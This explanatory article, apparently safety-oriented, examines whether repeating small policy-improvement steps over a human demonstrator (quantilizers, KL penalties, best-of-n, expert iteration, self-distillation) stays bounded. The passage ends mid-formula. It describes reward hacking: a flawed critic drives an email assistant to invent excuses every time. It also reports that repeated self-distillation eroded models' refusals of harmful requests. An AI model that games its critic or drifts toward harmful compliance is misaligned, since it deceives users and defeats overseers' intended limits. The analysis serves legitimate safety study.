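# Repeated small improvements over a human demonstrator: policy iteration and the question of what keeps it bounded

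## What is a small improvement over a demonstrator, and why repeat it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to copy a person's behavior from recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize a numerical reward. Developers of large language models use both. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence: training on a large body of text, then fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, then reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer.

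That last stage can change the model a little or a lot. After a small change, the model still acts much like the people it imitated, but does somewhat better by the reward model's score. Several AI safety proposals depend on keeping the change small. But a developer can repeat the small improvement again and again, and the procedure itself doesn't determine when to stop.

### Policies, values and critics

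Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, and a reward for taking an action in a state. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person whom the system imitates is the demonstrator. The demonstrator also has a policy, the human policy π0, although nobody could write it down.

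The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the total reward one can expect from that state onward if π makes every choice. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite when the task has no end. The value of an action is a small variation on this:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ V^π(s′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. The formula gives the expected total if the agent takes action a now and π makes every choice after that. When π is the human policy π0, Q^π0(s, a) is the expected total if the machine makes this one decision and the human makes all the later ones. A developer can estimate that quantity from records of human behaviour alone, because the records show what followed when people took each action and then made the later choices themselves. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) built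 a method on such estimates in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*.

The critic is the function that supplies the scores. It may be the exact Q^π0, a neural network's estimate of it, or a reward model. An improvement step changes the policy by shifting probability toward actions the critic scores higher. Oren and colleagues note that if the critic is exact, a step that raises the average score in every state is a true improvement, meaning that no state's value falls and at least one rises, unless the policy was already optimal. An estimated critic doesn't guarantee this, and in practice nearly every critic is an estimate.

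### Three ways to take one step

Suppose an office assistant program has learned how to answer email from one employee's past replies. A colleague asks to move a meeting, and the employee does not want to. The critic scores replies by how pleased the colleague is likely to be. This measure is usually reasonable, but here it gives the top score to an invented excuse, which the employee writes about once in a thousand such replies. The table shows one improvement step in each of three common forms.

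| Reply | Critic's score | Human policy | Greedy step | KL-penalised step, β = 1 | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Polite refusal | 1 | 40.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 56.0% |
| Polite refusal, other times offered | 2 | 9.9% | 0% | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| Invented excuse | 3 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Average score | | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| KL divergence from the human policy (nats) | | 0 | 6.91 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

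The greedy step puts all probability on the action the critic rates highest. If the critic's values were exact, no other single step could improve the policy more, but with this critic the greedy step produces an assistant that lies every time.

A KL-penalised step maximises the average score minus a charge for departing from some reference policy, here π0. The charge is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

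KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π0(a) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes large when the new policy often does what the reference almost never does, which is why the greedy step costs 6.91 nats. The best policy under the penalty has a simple closed form:

π1(a | s) = π0(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each action keeps its human probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A larger β means a smaller step. As β shrinks toward zero the result approaches the greedy step, except that an action the human never takes keeps a probability of zero.

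Best-of-n draws n candidates from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. For continuous scores without ties, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the resulting probability of an output y as n · π0(y) · F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the fraction of the human policy's outputs that score no higher than y. No output can become more than n times as likely as before. The KL divergence from π0 is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 3.6 for n = 100. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the exact solution to a KL-penalised step when the score is, roughly, the logarithm of an output's rank among the human policy's outputs and β equals 1/(n − 1).

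Best-of-n uses a lot of compute because the model must generate n candidates for every answer it gives. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how it also delays live voice systems, which can't begin to speak until the candidates are complete and one has been selected. The usual solution is distillation, which means training a new policy to produce directly what the improved but slower procedure produces. In the simplest version, a developer collects the winning candidates and trains the model to imitate them. This is imitation learning again, with a better demonstrator. The office assistant then writes on its first attempt the kind of reply it used to get by drafting two and discarding one. One improvement step followed by one distillation is a round.

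### The case for a single bounded step

Both of the smaller steps in the table cut curt refusals by at least half and keep the invented excuse below 1% of replies. The excuse's share grows by a larger factor than any other reply's (more than eightfold under the KL penalty), but it was almost zero to begin with. A bounded step is attractive because it gains some of the benefit of optimization while most behaviour remains the sort of thing the human might have done.

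The quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a formal version of this idea. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by the critic's score and picks at random from the top fraction q. When the distribution weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, the result is what MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls a "compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". Its example is a system asked to reduce cancer rates. An unrestrained maximizer might do so by spreading some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this because hardly any human would, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very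 likely safe but selecting hard on a flawed criterion may leave only bad apples to choose from.

The KL penalty appeals for the same reason. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is named after the principle behind it and grants that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference policy, a tight enough penalty keeps it very unlikely. Small steps are also practical because developers can test them on old data before deployment. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and estimates a candidate's expected harm by weighting each recorded observation by how likely the candidate is to act that way, relative to the safe policy. As long as those ratios stay under a fixed limit, records of the safe policy are enough to check whether the candidate stays within the tolerated risk, but not if the candidate mostly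 does things absent from the records.

Experiments give the single step moderate support. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used three simulated tasks in which the critic measured the wrong thing. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but its score was its average forward lean. A reinforcement learner that pursued the score leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer, which imitated only the top 1% of human-controlled runs as ranked by the same faulty score, did substantially better than plain imitation of all the runs. On the other two tasks, a car in a valley and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. They did better than the full optimizer on all three tasks.

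Brandfonbrener and colleagues found larger gains on a standard set of simulated control tasks, where the demonstrators are mostly other programs. With a middling demonstrator for a hopping robot, imitation scored 49.8, one best-of-n step 69.7 and one KL-penalised step 83.3. Repeating the KL-penalised step, with a new critic each time, scored 53.0. Repetition did better in some cases where the demonstrator acted at random, scoring 13.7 against 6.9 on a simulated running task. They advise that a single step often suits a demonstrator who is already fairly good, as we would hope a human demonstrator is.

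All of this assumes that the starting distribution deserves trust. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend human behaviour as a starting point, at least against the gravest danger. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A program that seized such control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Because the target of training is itself safe, they argue, better imitation should take a program further from that outcome. The essay *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* adds that a faithful simulation of a human could run faster as hardware improved, which would in effect make it a superhuman researcher whom people had reason to trust. It leaves open how such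 a simulation could safely improve itself. The main objection is that a learned imitation is not the same as the human. Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations a careful imitator must give some probability to actions the human would never take, and that a later improvement step can exploit this.

### Why developers repeat the step

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that after one round of distilling best-of-n, a model can at most match best-of-n of the policy it started from. Sessa and colleagues saw this limit in a text-summarization experiment. When they distilled best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 once, the reward rose and then levelled off, soonest for the smallest n.

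A developer who wants a larger improvement could choose a larger n at the outset, but Sessa and colleagues list the drawbacks. Sampling takes more compute as n grows, and small errors in estimating an output's rank matter more. Past some point, which nobody knows in advance, a larger n also brings overoptimization, in which the critic's score keeps rising while what people wanted gets worse.

They solved this by keeping n at 2 or 4 and repeating the procedure from the improved model, which replaced the reference policy each time (a moving reference). The reward kept rising where the single-round runs had stalled. Their practical version needs only three samples per prompt, one from the current policy and two from the reference. Its reference is a running average of the model's weights, so it lags behind the model. Google DeepMind used this version to fine-tune released models, including Gemma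 1.1.

Each round also starts from a better policy, which makes the next search more productive. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a policy run without search at test time succeeded on 13.3% of tasks at first, 20.0% after one round of distillation and 46.7% after two. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a similar loop. In every round, the system faces 1,000 new problems. It draws 100 candidate actions from its policy, simulates the first 20 timesteps of each, discards those that fail and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. Developers then fine-tune the policy and the critic on the results, so the next candidates come from a better policy.

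No single round looks alarming, because each round of best-of-2, whether the first or the fifth, can at most double the frequency of the office assistant's invented excuse. A developer who approved the first round has the same reasons to approve the next, plus a record of better scores.

Those grounds are weaker than they look, because the case for a bounded step rests on comparing the new policy with π0. The second round starts from π1 and the third from π2, so the limit on each step applies only to the distance from the latest model. A policy can therefore be one small step from its predecessor but far from anything a human would do. The loop is a form of policy iteration, a classical algorithm that may start from an arbitrary policy, according to the textbook section *9.5 Decision Processes* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Its end point depends on the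 critic. Developers have three obvious ways to limit the total change. They can cap the number of rounds, make the steps smaller each round in the hope that the total stays finite, or keep π0 as a fixed reference and penalize every new policy for its full distance from it.

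## Why does repeating the step amount to policy iteration, and where does it end?

Ronald Howard set out policy iteration in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. The algorithm starts from any policy and computes the value of every state under it. It then improves the policy by taking a greedy step in every state at once, and evaluates the result. It repeats these steps until a greedy step no longer changes anything. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard modern account. It assumes that the developer knows the rules of the environment exactly, so the critic makes no errors. No developer of a language model has that knowledge, but the error-free case shows what kind of policy the loop moves toward.

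### The policy improvement theorem

A greedy step looks only one move ahead. Its scores assume that the old policy makes every later choice, when in fact the new policy will make those choices too. It is therefore not obvious that a change which looks good for one move will still be good when the agent makes it everywhere. The policy improvement theorem settles the matter. Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one, and suppose that in every state

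Σ π′(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s)

where the sum runs over the actions. Then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state, and wherever the first inequality is strict, so is the second.

The proof applies the assumption at the starting state, then at the next state, and so on:

V^π(s) ≤ E[ R₁ + γ V^π(s₁) ]

≤ E[ R₁ + γ R₂ + γ² V^π(s₂) ]

≤ … ≤ E[ R₁ + γ R₂ + γ² R₃ + … ] = V^π′(s)

The expectations are over actions chosen by the new policy, π′. In each line π′ makes one more of the decisions, and discounting shrinks the remaining term toward zero.

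The theorem sets no minimum step size. KL-penalised steps and best-of-n both raise the average score in any state where the policy mixes actions with different scores. With an exact critic, they meet the theorem's condition as a greedy step does, and repeating them is policy iteration with smaller steps.

The greedy version has to finish. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and since every round produces a strictly better one, the algorithm never returns to a policy it has left. It can stop only when no action in any state scores higher than the one the policy already takes:

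V(s) = max Q(s, a), for every state s

This is the Bellman optimality equation. With a discount factor below 1 it has exactly one solution, the value of an optimal policy. The starting policy does not appear in it. (A KL-penalised step leaves every action some probability, so that version closes in on the optimum without quite arriving.)

### Improve, then distill

Howard's algorithm stores the policy in a table with one row per state and records an improvement by overwriting some rows. A neural network has no such table, so distillation replaces overwriting, and the network must generalize the improvement to situations the training examples don't cover.

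Anthony, Tian and Barber built an algorithm on this division of labour and named it expert iteration (*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, 2017). They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. The expert is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations from a position, using the apprentice's proposals to choose which ones to explore. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the search in the next round.

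Anthony and colleagues note that expert iteration becomes a version of policy iteration if a simpler search replaces the expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration whose improvement step looks several moves ahead. In *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018), Sun, Gordon and colleagues give such methods a common framework with two policies, a fast one kept for use and a slow one that exists only during training. A planner finds the best slow policy within a fixed distance of the fast one. The fast policy then imitates the slow one, again moving only a limited distance.

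| Howard's algorithm | Repeated best-of-n | Expert iteration | Dual policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Language model | Apprentice network | Fast policy |
| Evaluation | Critic scores each candidate | Simulated games, sometimes with a value network | Learned model of the environment predicts outcomes |
| Improvement | Keep the best of n | Tree search | Planning near the fast policy |
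| Overwriting the table | Distillation | Training a new apprentice | Imitating the planner |

The Hex experiments show how far such a loop can improve on its starting point. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds. The final program, which had learned from no human games, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the same loop for Go. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the loop in language models as an approximate form of modified policy iteration, the variant in which evaluation stops early.

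### A worked example: stop or climb

A simple example is a task with two states, A and B. In A, "stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while "climb" gives no reward and leads to B. In B, "finish" gives a reward of 5 and "slip" gives 0. The human climbs 10% of the time and, once in B, finishes 10% of the time. The task takes at most two moves, so we can leave out the discount.

Under the human policy, B is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so climbing scores 0.5 and stopping scores 1. The first greedy round therefore produces a policy that always stops at A. That policy would also finish in B, because finishing scores higher than slipping. Once the developer evaluates the new policy, B and climbing are both worth 5, so the policy from the second round climbs.

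| Policy | Climbs at A | Finishes at B | Score of climbing | Value of A | Value of A if finishing really loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| After round 1 | 0% | 100% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 5 | −10 |

A third round doesn't change the policy, which now climbs and then finishes on every attempt. The human did both in one attempt out of a hundred.

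The last column covers the case where the critic's 5 is a mistake and finishing actually loses 10. Round 1 is then a real improvement, from 0.80 to 1, because the policy no longer climbs. Tests would confirm the gain, but they would not show what the policy has learned to do in B, because it never goes there. For the same reason, new records of its behaviour would contain nothing to correct the critic. Round 2 then changes the policy based on the critic's error. If the developer had kept the scores from the human policy, climbing would still have scored 0.5 and the policy would have kept stopping at A.

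Smaller steps lead to the same policy. With a KL-penalised step at β = 1 that uses the latest policy as its reference each time, the share of climbing first falls from the human's 10% to 6.3%, which makes the policy look more cautious than the human. It then rises to 73% in the second round and 99% in the third.

### What the demonstrator can still decide

Starting from a different human would change the steps the loop takes but not where it ends. If the human finished 90% of the time, B would be worth 4.5 at the outset, and the loop would already climb in the first round. Changing the critic does change where the loop ends. If the critic scored finishing at 0.8 instead of 5, the loop would settle on stopping at A, whichever human we started from.

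An exception arises if the human never finishes in B. Best-of-n and KL-penalised steps can't introduce finishing, so B stays worthless and the loop ends at "stop". In such cases, the loop ends at the critic's optimum among the actions the human sometimes takes. This restriction gives less protection than one might hope, because a neural network that imitates a human rarely assigns an action a probability of exactly zero. Designers may also remove the restriction on purpose. For example, the search Anthony and colleagues used tries every available move at least once, so that the apprentice never rules a move out completely.

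A loop can also miss the optimum because it never reaches the states where it would have to improve. Bertsekas (2021), in *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming*, analysed a version that improves the policy only in the states a running system visits. It settles on a policy after finitely many stages, but that policy is optimal only in a local sense. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' bound on the final policy's shortfall grows with the mismatch between the states where the task starts and the states an optimal policy would visit. The human demonstrator's habits matter here because they determine which states appear in the early data.

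Distillation adds losses of its own. Anthony and colleagues point out that a new apprentice that only imitates can't be expected to outplay its expert, so an imperfect copy slows the loop. But imperfect copying does less damage than it might seem. Their first networks picked a different move from the search in about 47% of positions, but a network of this kind trained on more data won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. It also doesn't matter much that the expert keeps changing. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner's average shortfall still shrinks toward zero when its supervisor improves during training, even measured against the final supervisor's choices.

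Errors in evaluation are more serious. Sun and colleagues consider a planner that relies on a learned model of the environment. The model's predictions are off by δ on average in the states the current policy visits, and the planner may move a distance α from that policy. The guaranteed improvement then shrinks by an amount of the order of

γδ / (1 − γ) + γα / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 the multipliers are 99 and 9,900, so a small error can cancel the guarantee. Game-playing programs avoid much of this problem because their developers know the rules exactly. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of software agents that improves in rounds. It draws the same contrast between tree search, which provably improves on its apprentice, and the system's own verifier, which can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Such errors move the end point away from the true optimum, but not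 back toward the human.

### How many rounds does it take?

Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, starts from the well-known result that each greedy round shrinks the largest gap in any state between the policy's value and the optimal value to at most γ times its previous size. This guarantees that at least nine tenths of the original gap is gone after 22 rounds if γ = 0.9, and after 230 rounds if γ = 0.99.

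Yinyu Ye proved in 2011, in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, that for a fixed discount factor the number of rounds needed to reach an exact optimum grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Scherrer tightened the limit to

(m − n) · ⌈ (1/(1 − γ)) · log(1/(1 − γ)) ⌉

where n is the number of states and m the number of state-action pairs. Both results are very loose in practice. Sutton and Barto's chapter has an example in which a manager moves rental cars between two sites overnight. Each site holds up to 20 cars and the manager can move up to five, which makes 441 states with at most eleven actions each, and γ is 0.9. If we count eleven actions everywhere, there are about 10^459 deterministic policies. Ye's limit comes to about 280 million rounds and Scherrer's to about 106,000. Policy iteration, starting from the policy of never moving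 a car, needed four. In another of the *Dynamic Programming* examples, a small grid that an agent must leave by the shortest path, a single greedy step from random wandering gives an optimal policy.

Policy iteration is far slower in the worst cases. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) constructs tasks without discounting in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye (2026) proved in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that this can happen even when the environment is deterministic and no state has more than two actions. In their construction, the successive policies represent the binary numbers in order. Each extra binary digit requires 118 more states and doubles the length of the count. The result doesn't contradict Ye's theorem, because the discount factor in these tasks moves extremely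 close to 1 as the number of states grows.

Policy iteration is typically fast because it is connected to Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent and solving for the tangent instead. Puterman and Brumelle (1979) made this connection in *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration in Stationary Dynamic Programming*. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the value equation for any one policy is linear. The Bellman optimality equation takes the maximum over all these linear equations, which gives a bent surface, and the current greedy policy supplies the flat piece that touches it at the current estimate. Evaluating that policy solves the flat piece exactly, which is a Newton step.

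Close to the solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)* (2022) proves that policy iteration does the same, even though the function being solved has corners. *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* (2023) proves a similar result for versions that add a smoothing penalty. The connection to Newton's method is less useful far from the solution. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) points out that it doesn't give a rate of convergence by itself, because the conditions for one are hard to check on a real task, and favors the analysis that began with Ye.

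A few full greedy rounds with a good critic may get most of the way to the critic's optimum, but no theorem guarantees that the first round will bring the largest gain. *OptProver* (2026), which applied expert iteration to a language model that writes formal proofs, reports its largest gain in the first round and smaller gains afterwards. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, however, the second round brought about four times the gain of the first. The second gain was also larger in the stop-or-climb task, at 4 compared with 0.05 for the first, so a small first gain is weak evidence that the next will be small too.

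### Does self-distillation guarantee improvement?

Some developers of language models now use self-distillation, a loop without a separate critic. The model attempts a problem. A copy of the model receives extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message, and assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in the attempt. Training then adjusts the model to match those probabilities more closely, so the informed copy serves as the improved policy.

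Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, worked out when this is a sound improvement step. If the copy's probabilities matched those produced by a KL-penalised step from the current model, with correctness as the score, imitating the copy would push the model in the same direction as maximising reward. They measured both directions and found that they agreed weakly. On one family of models, the self-distillation direction often pointed away from the change that would have raised reward on new problems.

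Their training runs fit that finding. An earlier study had reported that SDPO, a self-distillation method, beat GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, on a set of programming problems. That study trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems out of training. On those, GRPO raised the scores of three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. When they trained a model with SDPO on one of four science subjects, its average accuracy in the domains it hadn't trained on fell by 7 to 17 points. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, saw drops of up to 40% in mathematics. They trace the damage to the informed copy, which expresses little doubt because it already has the answer. The model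 learns to express as little doubt, even on problems where doubt would have helped.

Even in principle, having a better teacher doesn't guarantee that a step towards it will improve the model. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with an example that has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The model gives them 5%, 80% and 15% of the time, averaging 0.45, and the teacher 55%, 1% and 44%, averaging 0.555. SDPO minimises the KL divergence of the model from the teacher, which mixes their probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Because the teacher almost never gives the answer worth 0.5, a small step sharply reduces that answer's probability, and much of the freed probability goes to the answer worth 0. A step a tenth of the way to the teacher lowers the model's average to about 0.43.

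Their remedy is to train with a forward cross-entropy loss, which mixes the probabilities directly. The same small step then gives 0.46. They prove that a sufficiently small step of this kind improves the model if the teacher is better on average, the model can represent the change, and the mix of situations it encounters stays fixed. In their programming experiment, 48.2% of attempts passed every test, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. However, they trained on public tests and scored on private ones, a setup close to the one that had hidden SDPO's overfitting. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) obtains a guarantee by confining each update to a region where raising a computable lower bound also raises the true objective.

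A loop without such a guarantee can still move far from its starting point. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that models that initially refused harmful requests could comply with more and more of them over repeated rounds, even when the extra information was harmless.

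## Does it matter whether the critic is re-estimated after each round?

In the stop-or-climb task, the second round found the better plan only because the developer had evaluated the first round's policy before taking another step. A developer could instead skip that evaluation, or base it on records that the new policy did not produce. These three options give different loops, though all of them alternate improvement with distillation.

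| Loop | Whose later choices the scores assume | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen critic | The human's | What followed when the human took over |
| Critic re-estimated from old data | The latest policy's | The same human records, reused every round |
| Critic re-estimated from new experience | The latest policy's | Fresh attempts by the latest policy |

Repeated improvement is policy iteration in the full sense only if the critic is re-estimated after each round. With a frozen critic, every round shifts more probability toward the actions that score best under the human's action values, Q^π0, so repetition ends at the greedy policy for those values. In stop-or-climb, three KL-penalised steps at β = 1 cut the share of climbing to 2.4% with a frozen critic but raised it to 99% with re-estimation.

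Freezing the critic therefore limits which plans the loop can find. A plan that works only if the machine makes several unusual choices in a row gets a low score, because the frozen critic scores each choice as if a human will make the later ones. But freezing doesn't limit how far the loop can exploit the critic's errors. The office assistant's critic overrates the invented excuse, so after enough small steps with that critic, the assistant lies every time.

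Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, prove a bound that shows what a fixed critic does guarantee. Let F be the true objective, and suppose the critic misjudges it by at most ε for every policy the loop visits. If each round solves its penalised problem exactly, then after K rounds

F(π_K) − F(π0) ≥ Σ d(π_k, π_k−1)² / (2h_k) − 2ε

where d is the distance between successive policies and h_k is the size of the step allowed in round k. The critic's error counts once, however many rounds there are. However, ε has to cover every policy along the way, and it is likely to grow as the policies move away from anything in the human records.

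Re-estimating the critic matters for systems that act over many steps. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, frozen and re-estimated values are the same, because the score of an answer doesn't depend on any later choice. Developers may still retrain the reward model on new human labels, but that is a different kind of update.

### Imitation with the human's values

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduces AggreVaTe, an algorithm that deliberately uses a frozen critic. An earlier method, DAgger, trained a learner to agree with an expert and treated all disagreements as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell point out that a learner driving near a cliff could score well on this measure by going straight over the edge, because from there the expert only ever goes straight and is easy to imitate.

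AggreVaTe instead scores actions by their consequences. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over and finishes the trip. The action's score is the cost of the rest of the trip. The algorithm adds the result to all earlier data, trains a new policy to choose low-cost actions, and repeats. New rounds change the situations in which it collects scores, but each score still measures the cost when the expert finishes the trip. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore describes AggreVaTe as a robust way to take one approximate step of policy iteration from the expert.

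The assumption can do harm when the learner is less skilled than the expert. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. The short road looks better if an expert who can handle it is driving, so the learner takes it and eventually falls off, even if it could have driven the long road safely.

AggreVaTe becomes a form of approximate policy iteration when the expert and the learner swap roles. The expert acts first, and the learner takes over after the trial action, so the scores measure the learner's own future costs. AggreVaTe's guarantee compares the learner with the expert, while the swapped version is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the learner can represent, provided that policy visits nearly the same situations as the expert. The allowance for a mismatch can grow with the square of the number of decisions, so the guarantee is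 weak for policies that would lead the learner into situations the expert rarely visits.

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows how much a frozen critic can reduce performance. If the critic's state values differ from the optimal ones by ε, there are tasks in which the greedy policy falls short of the optimum by an amount on the order of γε/(1 − γ), which is 99ε when γ = 0.99. Because ε includes the expert's own shortcomings, measuring the expert's values perfectly wouldn't remove it. The paper proposes planning k moves ahead and using the expert's values only after that, which reduces the multiplier to the order of γ^k/(1 − γ^k). With γ = 0.99, that is about 9.5 for ten moves and 1.5 for fifty.

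Freezing the critic therefore restricts plans much less when the improvement step is a tree search. A search two moves deep would find "climb, then finish" without any re-estimation. Even an improvement step that looks only one move ahead can beat every recorded run. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes a controller that learns from a plant's past operation and scores each action as if historical practice will continue afterwards. Because the controller chooses again at every state, it can combine good actions from different runs.

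### One round against many on old data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied how one step of policy improvement compares with many. Their control tasks came from D4RL, a benchmark on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The algorithms could learn only from recorded data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave each version the same 100,000 policy updates. One version used them all for a single improvement step, with a critic that estimated the demonstrator's values. Another divided them into five rounds and re-estimated the critic in each. A third alternated one policy update with two critic updates. All three penalised KL divergence from the original demonstrator, so the comparison isolates the effect of the critic. The table gives each version's average score over three simulated robots, using the best of six penalty strengths for each version.

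| Demonstrator | One round | Five rounds | Continual re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Mixture of middling and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The first row is the most consistent, since the single round won on all three robots. In the second row, nearly all of the five-round version's deficit comes from one robot, where its results varied widely between runs.

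They identify two causes of failure. The first is distribution shift. As a policy moves away from the demonstrator, fewer of the records show the results of the actions it would take, so estimates of its value get worse. To test this, they trained new critics on a separate set of the demonstrator's records. The critics' squared errors tended to be larger for policies with a larger KL divergence from the demonstrator.

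The second cause is repeated exploitation of the same errors. Suppose the critic's estimates contain an error e(s, a) that depends on the records but not on the policy. Then the estimated value of any policy is

Q̂^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + E[ Σ γ^t e(s_t, a_t) ]

where the expectation follows the states and actions that π will go through. The errors act as a second reward added to the real one. Each round finds a policy that collects more of this false reward, and the next evaluation passes it back to earlier states. The effect showed up as overestimation in the critics used for training, while critics trained independently on new records from the demonstrator did not have the same bias.

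A 15-by-15 grid with one good cell and two walls of bad ones illustrates the problem. The bad cells' rewards average −0.5 but vary a lot. The algorithm is given the effects of each move and estimates only the rewards. When the demonstrator acted optimally 20% of the time and randomly otherwise, it rarely visited the bad cells, so a few of them had high estimated rewards by chance. The policy from the first round was better than any later one. When the demonstrator instead headed toward the bad cells 20% of the time, many rounds did far better than one. The data then gave accurate estimates of the bad cells but included few visits to the good cell, so the demonstrator's own values gave little guidance toward it.

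Many rounds therefore help when the records cover the alternatives well and the demonstrator is poor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested mixtures of records from random and middling demonstrators, and a single round did better once even a small share came from the middling ones. With a very strong penalty, all the versions performed alike, because their policies stayed so close to the demonstrator that their values were almost the same. Existing theorems also give a lower limit on the improvement from a single round, which falls as the policy moves away from the demonstrator. Brandfonbrener and colleagues knew of no similar result for many rounds on old data.

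Re-estimating the critic doesn't require moving the reference policy. The general algorithm in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) produces a new critic each round but applies it to the same baseline policy.

### When many rounds amount to one

Another way to control errors is to keep the many rounds but make the critic pessimistic, by lowering its scores for actions that are rare in the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a well-known example. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* that one version of this idea ends at the same policy as a single step of policy improvement.

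In their version, when the weight on pessimism is 1, the critic for any policy π settles at

Q^π0(s, a) · π0(a | s) / π(a | s)

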